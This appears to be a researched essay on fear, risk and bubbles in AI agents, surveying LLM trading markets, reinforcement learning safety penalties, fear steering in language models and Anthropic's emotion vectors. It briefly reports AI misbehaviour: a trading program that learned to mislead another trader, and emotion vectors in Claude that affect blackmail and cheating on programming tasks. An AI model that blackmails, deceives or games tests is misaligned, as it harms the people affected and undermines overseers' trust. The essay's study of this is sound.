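Researchers have recently tested language models in experiments that reliably produce bubbles among people, in which traders buy and sell an imaginary asset whose true value they can calculate. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets with 20 copies of the same model and an asset worth 14 units. Prices stayed close to that value when the traders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. Even the least accurate model, GPT-3.5, had an average squared error of 26, compared with 430 for the average price in 19 human markets. These results seemed to suggest that traders without emotions might be less prone to bubbles, although one of three markets that mixed different models produced one.

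A larger experiment with newer models found much more variety. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 of them in groups of six over 50 periods. The asset pays an average of 3 per period and cash earns 5%, so the asset is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. Each model forecasts the price and earns more for being accurate, but the forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

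A mistaken forecast nearly comes true if everyone shares it. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100. In the second case, each forecaster still earns about 93% of the maximum under the experiment's payment formula.

Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, kept the price at or very near 60. Seven others made various errors without producing bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as prices above 300 for at least three periods. The remaining five did produce them:

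| | Markets with a bubble | Average periods to reach the peak | Average periods to lose half the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |

Four of these five models showed less panic than people did, if panic means a rush to sell after the peak. But all five inflated their bubbles faster than people did. The human figures come from only six markets, so small differences are weak evidence.

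The models that produced bubbles were mostly of middling ability. Weaker ones did not extrapolate a rising price aggressively enough, and the strongest worked out the asset's true value. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared. This suggests that traders who project a trend forward can produce a bubble without being excited. Saxena and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' design, training data and limited reasoning, not to emotion, but they did not examine the models' internal activity.

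Markets that mixed models were less predictable. With six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own, about half of 50 runs had a bubble, sometimes after a long calm. In another experiment, one stronger model traded alongside five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini each first forecast the correct value, 60, lost money by doing so, and switched to following the trend. Gemini earned more, partly by predicting the other models' forecasts, and widened the price swings, while GPT-5 Mini earned less and dampened them. A trader can therefore do well while making the market less stable, as the cautious firms did in 2010.

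*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found familiar human habits in language models. The models sold winning investments too readily and held on to losing ones, a habit that economists often attribute in people to a reluctance to admit a loss. The models also gave too much weight to recent prices, and changing their instructions made bubbles larger or smaller.

Nobody has tested whether language models would herd in live markets, meaning copy one another and ignore their own information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language models as traders, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings in their instructions. Even models that never copy each other could act together if they share training data and reach the same conclusion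 from the same news.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms used similar models, they could take similar positions and make a shock worse by acting alike under stress. It also said that trading systems might learn that crises are profitable and act to cause them. A small version of this occurred in one simulated market in the 2026 survey, where a trading program that could post on an imitation social network learned to mislead another trader that followed public sentiment, and raised its own profit by about half.

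## Reinforcement learning agents that maximise average reward

Most of the trading programs in the flash crash followed rules that people had written, whereas a reinforcement learning agent works out its own rules by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. How cautious it becomes depends on what the reward measures and on what happens during training.

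### A bet that is good on average

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Chance affects how well any policy does, so designers usually look for the one with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward from one attempt at the task. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this objective as

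*J*(π) = E[*G*]

where π is the policy, *G* is the return, and E means the average over everything that might happen. Many agents pursue the objective by learning value estimates. The estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that the agent expects on average if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and carries on from there. Later rewards usually count for slightly less.

An agent with this objective is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome and not about how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose it can have 4 points for certain, or take a gamble that pays 10 points with a probability of 99% and loses 500 with a probability of 1%. The gamble's average is

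0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = 4.9

so the agent gambles. It would choose differently if it looked only at its bad luck. Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. In the gamble, the worst 10% consists of the 1% chance of losing 500 and another 9% in which the agent wins 10:

(0.01 × (−500) + 0.09 × 10) / 0.10 = −41

The sure option is also worth 4 on this measure, so it now wins easily. It would still win if the share were much larger than 10%, because an agent that ignored slightly more than the luckiest 15% of outcomes would prefer the sure 4.

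Risk-neutrality is sensible if the agent can repeat the gamble many times and absorb its losses, as in the coin game that the patients won. Over 1,000 rounds, it would earn about 4,900 points from the gamble, compared with 4,000 from the sure option. But if the first loss permanently disables the agent, it has a 63% chance of being disabled within 100 rounds.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies conditional value at risk to safety costs, which it counts separately from reward. The usual safety constraint limits the average cost, so a policy can meet it while causing rare but severe damage. If one trip in 100 ends in a crash that costs 100, the average cost is only 1 per trip. The average for the worst tenth of trips is 10, so a limit on that figure is harder to meet for a policy that rarely crashes but does severe damage when it does.

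### Harms that the reward leaves out

Many agents look reckless because their reward leaves out a harm or counts too little of it, not because they are gambling on purpose. If the loss of 500 in the gamble stood for damage that people would value at 5,000, the true average would be about −40, and a risk-neutral agent that knew this would refuse. Such an agent can be very cautious when its reward weights every harm correctly.

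Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driverless cars and devised eight checks for their reward functions. One check is for harms that the reward function leaves out. Another finds the level of risk at which a reward function rates a risky option equal to a safe one, and compares it with the risk people would accept. Most of the reward functions failed the checks for risk tolerance.

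A simulated car shows how the check works. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, gave their car 10 points for reaching a goal and took away 10 for a collision. If the chance of a collision is *p*, an attempt earns

10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*

on average, leaving aside any discount for delay. This is more than the zero points for staying put whenever *p* is below 50%. By this reward, a car that crashed on four trips out of ten would be worth sending out. That did no harm in a simulator, but the same numbers on a street would be absurd.

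Designers sometimes try to make up for a poor reward by adding points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Knox and colleagues found this in 13 of the 19 papers. This can backfire. One paper's penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

### Optimism about what happens next

Agents can also take risks because they overestimate how well things will go. The standard illustration is cliff walking, from the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. An agent has to get from one bottom corner of a grid to the other, and the squares between them are a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The agent moves at random 10% of the time to try alternatives.

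Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods. After each step, both move the old value estimate part of the way towards a new target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)
- SARSA: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the next action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while SARSA uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random.

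Q-learning settles on the shortest route, along the cliff edge, while SARSA learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. On the usual grid, 12 squares wide and four high, the edge route takes 13 steps and the route along the top takes 17. Ten squares of the edge route lie directly above the cliff, where a random move has a one in four chance of going down. The agent therefore has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of these squares and about a 22% chance of falling somewhere along the edge. The edge route saves 4 points in steps but loses about 22 points on average to falls.

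The SARSA agent is no more averse to risk than the Q-learning agent. Both maximise an average, and both lose the same amount when they fall. SARSA stays further from the edge here because its estimates take its own random moves into account. Q-learning's estimates are correct for an agent that never moves at random, but this one often does. If the random moves were gradually phased out, the route along the edge would become the best one, and both methods would learn it.

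Q-learning has another bias towards optimism, because it relies on the highest of several noisy estimates, which is usually too high. Suppose ten actions are each worth −0.1 on average, and the agent has tried each one once, with results that vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking action will typically appear to be worth about 1.4. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, this bias makes Q-learning strongly favour a losing option at first. Double Q-learning remedies this by using one set of trials to pick the best action and a separate set to estimate its value.

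*Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (Broekens and Baarslag, 2014) used optimism of this kind to model human gamblers. Simulated agents walked through a maze to one of two exits. Exit A always gave a reward of 0.2. Exit B gave -0.2 nine times out of ten and 0.8 otherwise, an average of -0.1. Realistic agents weighted each action and outcome by how often it occurred. "Action-optimistic" agents assumed, as Q-learning does, that they would always choose the best action. "Outcome-optimistic" agents also assumed that the best outcome would follow, so they valued exit B at 0.8.

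Broekens and Baarslag ran 5,000 agents of each type for 5,000 moves. Only the outcome-optimistic agents came to prefer B strongly. A small punishment just before B delayed the gambling but did not prevent it. Such extreme optimism is unrealistic, but a milder version, which gave more weight to better outcomes without ignoring bad ones, also led to gambling when the wins were rarer and larger.

The model also includes a quantity called fear, which is the punishment an agent predicts from its current state. Early in training, both kinds of optimist had less of it than the realists, in this task and in three others. People who take big risks also tend to report little fear. In the model, optimism about outcomes causes both the low fear and the gambling, and the low fear does not itself cause the gambling. The outcome-optimistic gamblers later became more fearful as they kept losing at exit B.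 Their choices did not depend on this fear, so they kept gambling, much like the patients who could name the bad decks and still drew from them.

### Remembering a danger that no longer happens

An agent on a small grid can keep its value estimates in a table. For larger problems, designers usually train a neural network to produce them, and neural networks forget. As the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the recent experience on which the network trains. The network's estimates for dangerous situations drift, and the agent eventually returns to those situations. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember that it shouldn't. A bigger penalty does not solve this, because the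 network forgets the penalty too.

Their algorithm, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts danger:

1. The designers say which states count as catastrophes, such as losing a life in a game. They only have to be able to recognise one after it has happened.
2. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states before it in a "danger" memory. It puts states from safer stretches in a "safe" memory.
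3. The second network, *F*, learns to estimate the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Half of its training examples come from each memory, so it keeps seeing old dangers.
4. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this estimate from the target that the main network learns from:

new target = ordinary target − λ × *F*(*s′*)

The "fear factor" λ sets how much the predicted danger matters, and it rises gradually from zero.

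Training *F* on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples should make it overestimate danger. If only 1% of the states the agent meets are dangerous, *F* will give a state with a true 10% chance of catastrophe a score of about 92%. Such scores are poor estimates of probability, but they have the same effect as setting a smoke alarm's threshold low.

Lipton and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a simple game in which a player walks along a hill, earns more the higher it goes, and dies if it goes over the top. An ordinary agent soon learned to stop in time, but with more training it went back to always walking uphill and died repeatedly. With intrinsic fear and a λ of 40, every agent stopped dying within 14 attempts. The researchers also tried showing the main network more of its past catastrophes. This did not help, so the benefit seems to come from the warning beforehand and not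 just from remembering catastrophes.

The timing of the warning also mattered. In a game that involves balancing a pole on a cart, some agents kept failing because *F* gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Agents did better when *F* gave moderate warnings earlier.

With λ at 0.5, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary ones in each of three Atari video games. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in a few thousand attempts. But in *Seaquest*, the fearful agents died about as often as the ordinary ones. Lipton and colleagues suspect that they were trading lives for points, which is worthwhile for any agent when the points outweigh the penalty.

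Lipton and colleagues also worked out how much reward an agent could lose because of intrinsic fear. If *F* is accurate and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the average reward falls by at most λ × ε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ at 40, the limit reaches 1, the whole reward, once ε is 2.5%, so it no longer guarantees anything. Intrinsic fear is therefore safest to use where good behaviour stays far from danger. Driving in a crowded city does not meet that condition, because even the best driver is often a few seconds from a possible collision.

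### Fear before the first accident

An agent can learn intrinsic fear only after at least one catastrophe. McDuff and Kapoor looked for an earlier warning in the human pulse. They had four experienced drivers each steer a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while wearing a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled or anxious, blood moves away from the fingers and the pulse signal narrows. In one recording, the signal began to narrow before the driver hit a wall.

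A neural network learned to predict the pulse signal from the view through the windscreen, so the driving agent did not need a body. The agent's reward was then

*w* × task reward + (1 − *w*) × predicted calm

where *w* sets the balance between getting something done and staying calm. McDuff and Kapoor tried this on three tasks: keeping up speed, travelling far from the start, and reaching a goal. Agents with a mixture of the two rewards, such as a *w* of 0.25, learned faster than agents with either reward alone. They also learned to avoid collisions sooner than agents with no predicted calm in their reward. When *w* was very low, the car was safe but hardly moved.

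McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall by training another agent with a reward that rose with that distance. It did worse than the agent trained with the pulse-based reward. They believe that the pulse signal also reflects dangers such as turning too fast in a tight space. They also trained an agent with calm as its only reward at first, then reduced calm's share of the reward after every attempt. Its car went longer without a crash than one trained with a fixed share, which suggests that the fear signal was most useful while the agent knew little about driving.

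People also learn from each other what to fear. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to copy this in a simulated street, where the agent must walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the attempt without any penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no sign that it has made a mistake.

The researchers gave a memory network 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the road and 38 in which it did not. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with these examples and punished it when the match with the dangerous ones was close enough. A low threshold punished anything that looked a bit like approaching the road, while a high one punished only close matches. The maximum length of an attempt was 150 steps:

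| | Average steps before the attempt ended |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear, low threshold | 129 |
| Fear, middle threshold | 135 |
| Fear, high threshold | 108 |
| Fear based on single images | 61 |

The low and middle thresholds kept the agent out of the road for longer. But no agent learned the task, with or without fear. Those with fear earned an average task reward of 0.001 or less, compared with about 0.77 for an earlier method that starts from a known good policy. Sanchez and colleagues describe an agent whose threshold is too low as "traumatized" and compare its behaviour to an anxiety disorder.

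The agent that judged danger from single images did worst. It received a small punishment at nearly every step, wherever it was, so it could best reduce the total by walking into the road, which ended the attempt quickly. A designer who adds fear as a negative reward has to make sure that the agent can reduce the punishment by becoming safer, and not only by ending the attempt.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a related failure in a simulated agent that searches a grid for food, some of which is poisonous. After one disastrous plan, the agent can treat similar-looking plans as unsafe, even when one of them would be the best choice. It then stops trying them, so it collects no evidence that they are harmless. The paper compares this to a phobia and proposes a kind of therapy in which designers make the agent test the avoided plans again.

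### A driving agent with a fear limit

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe an agent whose fear signal can also work while it is driving. A set of models predicts what will happen over the next few moments, and the agent's fear is

*F* = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty of the prediction

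where β is a weight between 0 and 1. Since uncertainty counts, an unfamiliar scene can be frightening even when the models predict no particular accident. Waymo's cars might have benefited from something similar when they met closed freeways.

When fear passes a threshold, an expert briefly takes control, and the agent learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The threshold falls when the models' recent predictions have been wrong, so the expert takes over at a lower level of fear.

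Training also limits the agent's average fear. If the average rises above the limit, the penalty for fear increases, and if it falls below, the penalty shrinks. Designers therefore don't have to guess the right λ in advance. Hu and colleagues tested the result on 100 traffic scenarios from Waymo's recordings, and again after changing the behaviour of nearby vehicles to make collisions more likely. They compared it with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with an earlier fear-based method:

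| | SAC | Earlier fear-based method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, recorded traffic | 21.2% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| Collisions, dangerous traffic | 43.8% | 29.0% | 13.2% |
| Successful trips, dangerous traffic | 46.8% | 63.8% | 79.6% |
| Average speed, dangerous traffic | 8.4 m/s | 8.1 m/s | 7.9 m/s |

In dangerous traffic, the new method had 70% fewer collisions than SAC and completed far more of its trips, while driving only about 5% slower. A collision in nearly one of every 11 recorded scenarios would still be unacceptable on a real road.

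Fear may not be the only reason the new method was safer. The basic reward in this test subtracted only 1 point for a collision, no more than a car earned for one unit of forward progress. The new method also treated each violation as the end of the trip, with a penalty large enough to outweigh any reward from driving unsafely. SAC seems to have learned from the basic reward alone, so it was probably reckless partly because the penalty for crashing was too small.

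The new method also had an expert teacher. In another test, which switched the agents to an unfamiliar route, that expert had already trained on the route. HG-DAgger is a fairer comparison than SAC because it learns from an expert's corrections but has no fear signal of this kind. In 80 trials with a small wheeled robot, the new method reached the goal every time, HG-DAgger 70 times and SAC 47 times. The fear signal may well account for the ten extra successes over HG-DAgger, but HG-DAgger achieved most of the improvement over SAC without it.

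A limit on average fear also has the problem with averages. If the limit is 0.1, an agent can meet it by keeping its fear constant at 0.1, or by spending a tenth of its time at a fear of 1 and the rest at 0. Only the second agent is regularly close to disaster. The expert and the large penalty for violations are meant to handle those moments. A limit on the highest 10% of fear values would distinguish the two agents directly.

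### Penalty or emotion

Critics might reasonably question whether these signals should be called fear. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which Lipton co-wrote, lists "fear" among technical terms that carry everyday meanings without justification, and the criticism seems to apply to his own algorithm. Mathematically, intrinsic fear is a penalty. An agent that maximises the average of its reward minus λ*F* is still risk-neutral, but about the penalised total rather than the reward alone.

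The penalty is unusual because it comes from a learned prediction and applies before anything has gone wrong. Whether it counts as a functional emotion depends on when it acts. Moerland and colleagues describe two views of emotion in psychology. In some theories, emotion comes before a choice and influences it, while in others it is feedback that shapes later behaviour. Intrinsic fear, the pulse signal and the conditioning by example are all feedback. They change what the agent learns during training, and the agent then chooses its actions from what it has learned without using the fear signal, much as a person may keep away from a cliff out of habit without feeling afraid.

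The fear in the driving agent built by Hu and colleagues comes closer to human fear, because it can rise as a hazard develops and immediately change who controls the car. It is still far simpler than the fear Cosmides and Tooby describe, which also alters what a person notices, remembers and wants.

What the signal is called matters less than its drawbacks. Fear raised scores in the Atari games, but McDuff and Kapoor's car hardly moved when its reward consisted almost entirely of predicted calm. The effect on exploration is harder to measure, since an agent that avoids danger also learns less about it. Yet an agent that explores freely may not learn about a rare danger either. If it tries the gamble with a 1% chance of losing 500 and repeats it until it has made a hundred attempts, it has a 37% chance of never seeing the loss. It would then value the gamble at 10, even if it judged every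 option by its worst outcomes. To fear the gamble, it would have to learn about the loss from its designers or from somebody else's accident.

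## Fear added to models that judge damage and gambles

Designers of reinforcement learning agents have to build or train a fear signal. In a language model, researchers can look for an existing emotion vector for fear, which is a direction in the model's internal activations. They then steer the model by adding or subtracting this vector as it runs, and see how its decisions change. Zhou, of the University of Sydney's engineering faculty, steered a model that rates earthquake damage.

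### A model that rarely called a building unsafe

The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reads both images and text. It first wrote a report on photographs of each building, listing hazards such as leaning or collapse. It then compared the report with similar past cases and official inspection rules, and rated the building Green (inspected), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe). Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were unsafe.

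Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings (27.0%) and raised no false alarms. Zhou cites a similar result from a study of construction sites, in which Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o3 each found less than a third of the hazards.

A model might miss dangers because it can't see them, or because it needs too much evidence before it reports one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of unsafe buildings that the model flags, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of other buildings that it flags. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

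- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well the model distinguishes unsafe buildings from the rest, and a *d′* of 0 is no better than guessing. The criterion (*c*) measures how much evidence is required before the model classifies a building as unsafe. A *c* of 0 puts the threshold halfway between the typical evidence for unsafe buildings and the typical evidence for the rest, and a positive *c* puts it higher.

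A false-alarm rate of exactly zero would make *z*(*F*) infinite, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds a half to each count and one to each total:

- *H* = 10.5 / 38 = 0.276, so *z*(*H*) = −0.59
- *F* = 0.5 / 29 = 0.017, so *z*(*F*) = −2.11

This gives a *d′* of 1.52 and a *c* of 1.35. The model could tell unsafe buildings from safe ones moderately well, but its threshold for calling a building unsafe was very high. Replacing its own reports with accurate ones raised *d′* to 2.42, but *c* was still 0.91 and the model still missed 14 unsafe buildings.

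### More caution without better sight

Zhou started with photographs of scenes that people had labelled with emotions, removed those of damaged buildings, disasters and construction sites, and showed the rest to the model. Subtracting the model's average internal activity for neutral scenes from its average for frightening ones gave a fear direction. Zhou fixed this direction before using the test buildings, then added half of it to the model's activity at three of its 28 layers.

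For comparison, Zhou tried a random direction of the same size, and also lowered the unsteered model's threshold until it flagged as many buildings as the steered one. The counts below follow from the published rates and scores:

| | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
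| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Lower threshold, no steering | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Fear raised the hit rate from 27.0% to 75.7% and the false-alarm rate from zero to 36%. It lowered the criterion by 1.515 and sensitivity by 0.493, so the model became much more cautious but no better at judging damage. Neither the random direction nor a happiness direction had a significant effect on the hit rate. With the happiness direction, the model flagged one more unsafe building.

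The fall in sensitivity is less certain than the change in criterion. If the unsteered model had given a single false alarm, its *d′* would have been 1.04, almost the same as with fear, but the criterion would still have moved by about −1.27. The random direction reduced *d′* slightly more than fear did, so the fall may have little to do with fear.

Zhou argues that steering is better than lowering the threshold because it produced the same number of flags with a higher *d′*. But the difference was three more hits and three fewer false alarms, so a larger test could easily reverse it.

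It is also unclear whether the direction represents fear or unpleasant emotion in general. Zhou planned to compare it with sadness, but steering towards sadness made the model unusable at every strength tested. Adding fear had nearly all its effect while the model was writing its report, and the reports described more severe hazards on average. This increase in severity doesn't fully explain the effect, because subtracting fear also made the reports more severe, yet the model then flagged nothing.

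The study has one author and tested one model on 65 buildings, most of them unsafe. Only 40% of the model's ratings were correct before steering, compared with 66% for the published system it was meant to reproduce. Still, the change in criterion is too large to be explained by chance, and it went in opposite directions when Zhou added and subtracted fear. The change resembles how fear lowers people's threshold for judging something dangerous.

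### When the false alarms are worth it

In this test, adding fear led to 18 more unsafe buildings being caught, but also to 10 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing an unsafe building is more than 10/18, or about 0.6, times as bad as closing a safe one, and most people would say that missing an unsafe building is far worse than closing a safe one.

Whether adding fear is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe buildings are. Suppose they make up only 5% of a town's 1,000 buildings, and the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. Adding fear would then mean catching about 24 more of the 50 unsafe buildings and wrongly flagging 339 others. For that to be worthwhile, a miss would have to be at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true if a flag only leads to an inspection, but it is harder to argue if each flag forces a family out of its home.

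The two scores also imply a relative weight for needless closures and misses. If the evidence follows the bell curves that the theory assumes, evidence at the threshold is exp(*d′* × *c*) times as likely to come from an unsafe building as from another building. Without steering, this ratio was about 7.8. With 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others, the model was flagging a building only if it was at least 91% likely to be unsafe. By the threshold rule, that would be right if a needless closure were ten times as bad as a miss. Fear lowered the figure to 53%, which would be right if the two mistakes were almost equally bad.

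If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 9%, and even the steered model required too much evidence before flagging a building. But lowering the threshold further would produce many false alarms, because the model was poor at telling unsafe buildings from the rest. At its *d′* of 1.03, the best policy would wrongly flag 98% of the buildings that were not unsafe, which is little better than inspecting every building. With the *d′* of 2.42 that accurate reports made possible, the best policy would catch 99% of unsafe buildings and wrongly flag 44% of the rest. Fear can correct a badly placed threshold, but the correction causes fewer false alarms when the model is better at identifying unsafe buildings.

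### Fear in choices about money

Tak and colleagues tested whether fear also makes models more cautious with money. They offered Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With step-by-step reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model nearly always chose whichever option was worth more on average, so it was close to risk-neutral.

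The researchers added fear by prompting and by steering. When a prompt told this model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Steering it towards fear had a milder effect. The model gambled less often than before, but still gambled more when the gamble was worth more, as frightened people do. In coin tosses that could bring a gain or a loss, steering made it require a larger gain before it would risk any loss, while the prompt made it refuse every toss. A prompt to act angry made it accept some gambles worth less than the sure sum, which also fits the human pattern.

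Other results did not match human behaviour. People tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones, but most of the models did so almost every time. They also asked less to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, the reverse of what people usually do. Sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds. Steering had the same effect on two models, but a prompt to act sad made the smaller Qwen3 model slightly more averse. Without step-by-step reasoning, many models' choices hardly depended on what the gamble was worth, so a shift towards the sure sum is weak evidence about their attitude to risk.

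The models' written reasoning suggests that the prompts led them to play a role. In a typical passage, the model writes that the user wants a frightened person, reasons that such a person would avoid risk, and picks the safe option. In one example of steering, by contrast, the larger Qwen3 model had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It wrote that it was shaking, began to look for the worse option and lost track of the question before choosing the $100. Some of the caution that steering produces may therefore be confusion, especially at high strengths.

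In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a subtler prompt. They asked models to imagine an emotional scene but didn't name the emotion. The models then played the card game that the patients with brain injuries had lost. On average, the emotion made no significant difference to how well the models played, though anger had an effect in some cases. For example, after a bad start, an angry scene made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b more likely to stay with the losing decks. The weak results support the idea that models told to act afraid are mostly following an instruction.

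Steering also works better in some tasks than in others. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that when several small models had to accept or refuse a proposed split of money, steering shifted their choices the same way human choices shift. In a game about escalation, the effect was weak and sometimes slightly reversed. A designer therefore can't assume that a fear direction that works in one task will make a model careful in another.

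### How models bet without added emotion

Models can also take too many risks when nobody has tried to change their emotions. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, 90 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and compared their choices with those of 747 people. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as the people did and more often than the older models. It also showed no loss aversion, much like the two people with amygdala damage.

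A game with bad odds is a harder test. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. It paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so the average return on each dollar was

0.3 × $3 = $0.90

The best policy was to stop at once. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could choose its stake, from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind:

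| | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Average loss, free bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $60 |

Larger bets can empty an account faster, but they do not explain all of the difference. Lee and colleagues varied the rules for LLaMA, the model that went bankrupt most often. When the game set a stake of $70, LLaMA went bankrupt in only 2% of games, because it usually stopped after its first loss. When it could choose one stake of up to $70 and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could choose a new stake each round, under the same limit, it went bankrupt in 85%.

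The choice of stake after a loss therefore seems to cause most of the damage. Across the six models, the share of the remaining balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss. With fixed bets, the share rose by only 10%, because the balance had shrunk. These models responded to losses by risking more, unlike the patients in the card game, who forgot their losses too soon.

In a related game where every investment lost money on average, asking a model to set its own target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. The models raised their target during play in almost half of these games, so the target often failed as a signal to stop.

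Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, and missing information about the odds explains some of that behaviour. Only a quarter of the slot-machine prompts stated both the chance of winning and the payout, so in most games the model had to learn from experience that the machine was a bad bet. All six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

In two of the models, the researchers built a steering direction from the difference between bold and cautious bets. Adding it made the models place larger bets, and removing it made them place smaller ones. This direction isn't labeled as an emotion, but it affects risk-taking as an emotion might. The researchers had used a different direction to predict how boldly a model would bet, but adding that one did not change the size of the bets. A monitor that can detect risky betting may therefore not provide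 a way to stop it.

A model that refused every gamble, as the smaller Qwen3 model did when told to act afraid, would have lost nothing at the slot machine, but it would also have refused every favourable bet in the coin game that the patients won. Telling the models to maximise expected value is a more precise remedy. It narrowed the gap in bankruptcies between free and fixed bets in every model that had such a gap.

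## Emotion patterns that change how Claude acts

Steering a model towards fear shows what an added emotion does, but the argument for agents without emotions assumes that a model has no such states when nobody is steering it. The most detailed evidence on that assumption comes from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has vectors for 171 emotions. Some of these vectors affect whether the model blackmails people or cheats on programming tasks.

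### How Anthropic found the vectors

A language model first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Angry customers write differently from satisfied ones, so a model that represents what a writer feels can better predict the next words. Developers then train the model to play a character, in this case an assistant named Claude. They can't specify how Claude should behave in every situation, and Anthropic thinks the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people, including their emotional reactions.

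To find the vectors, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each emotion, then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. Contrasting the activity for different emotions gave them a vector for each one, much as contrasting photographs gave Zhou a fear direction. They could then measure how strongly the model's activity pointed along each vector at any moment, and use the vectors to steer the model.

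A vector built from stories might detect only emotional language, so the researchers ran the model on a large and varied collection of documents. Each vector responded most strongly to passages that clearly involved its emotion. The researchers also used prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user says they took a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active just before Claude began its answer, so the vectors must have been responding to what the dose meant rather than to emotional language.

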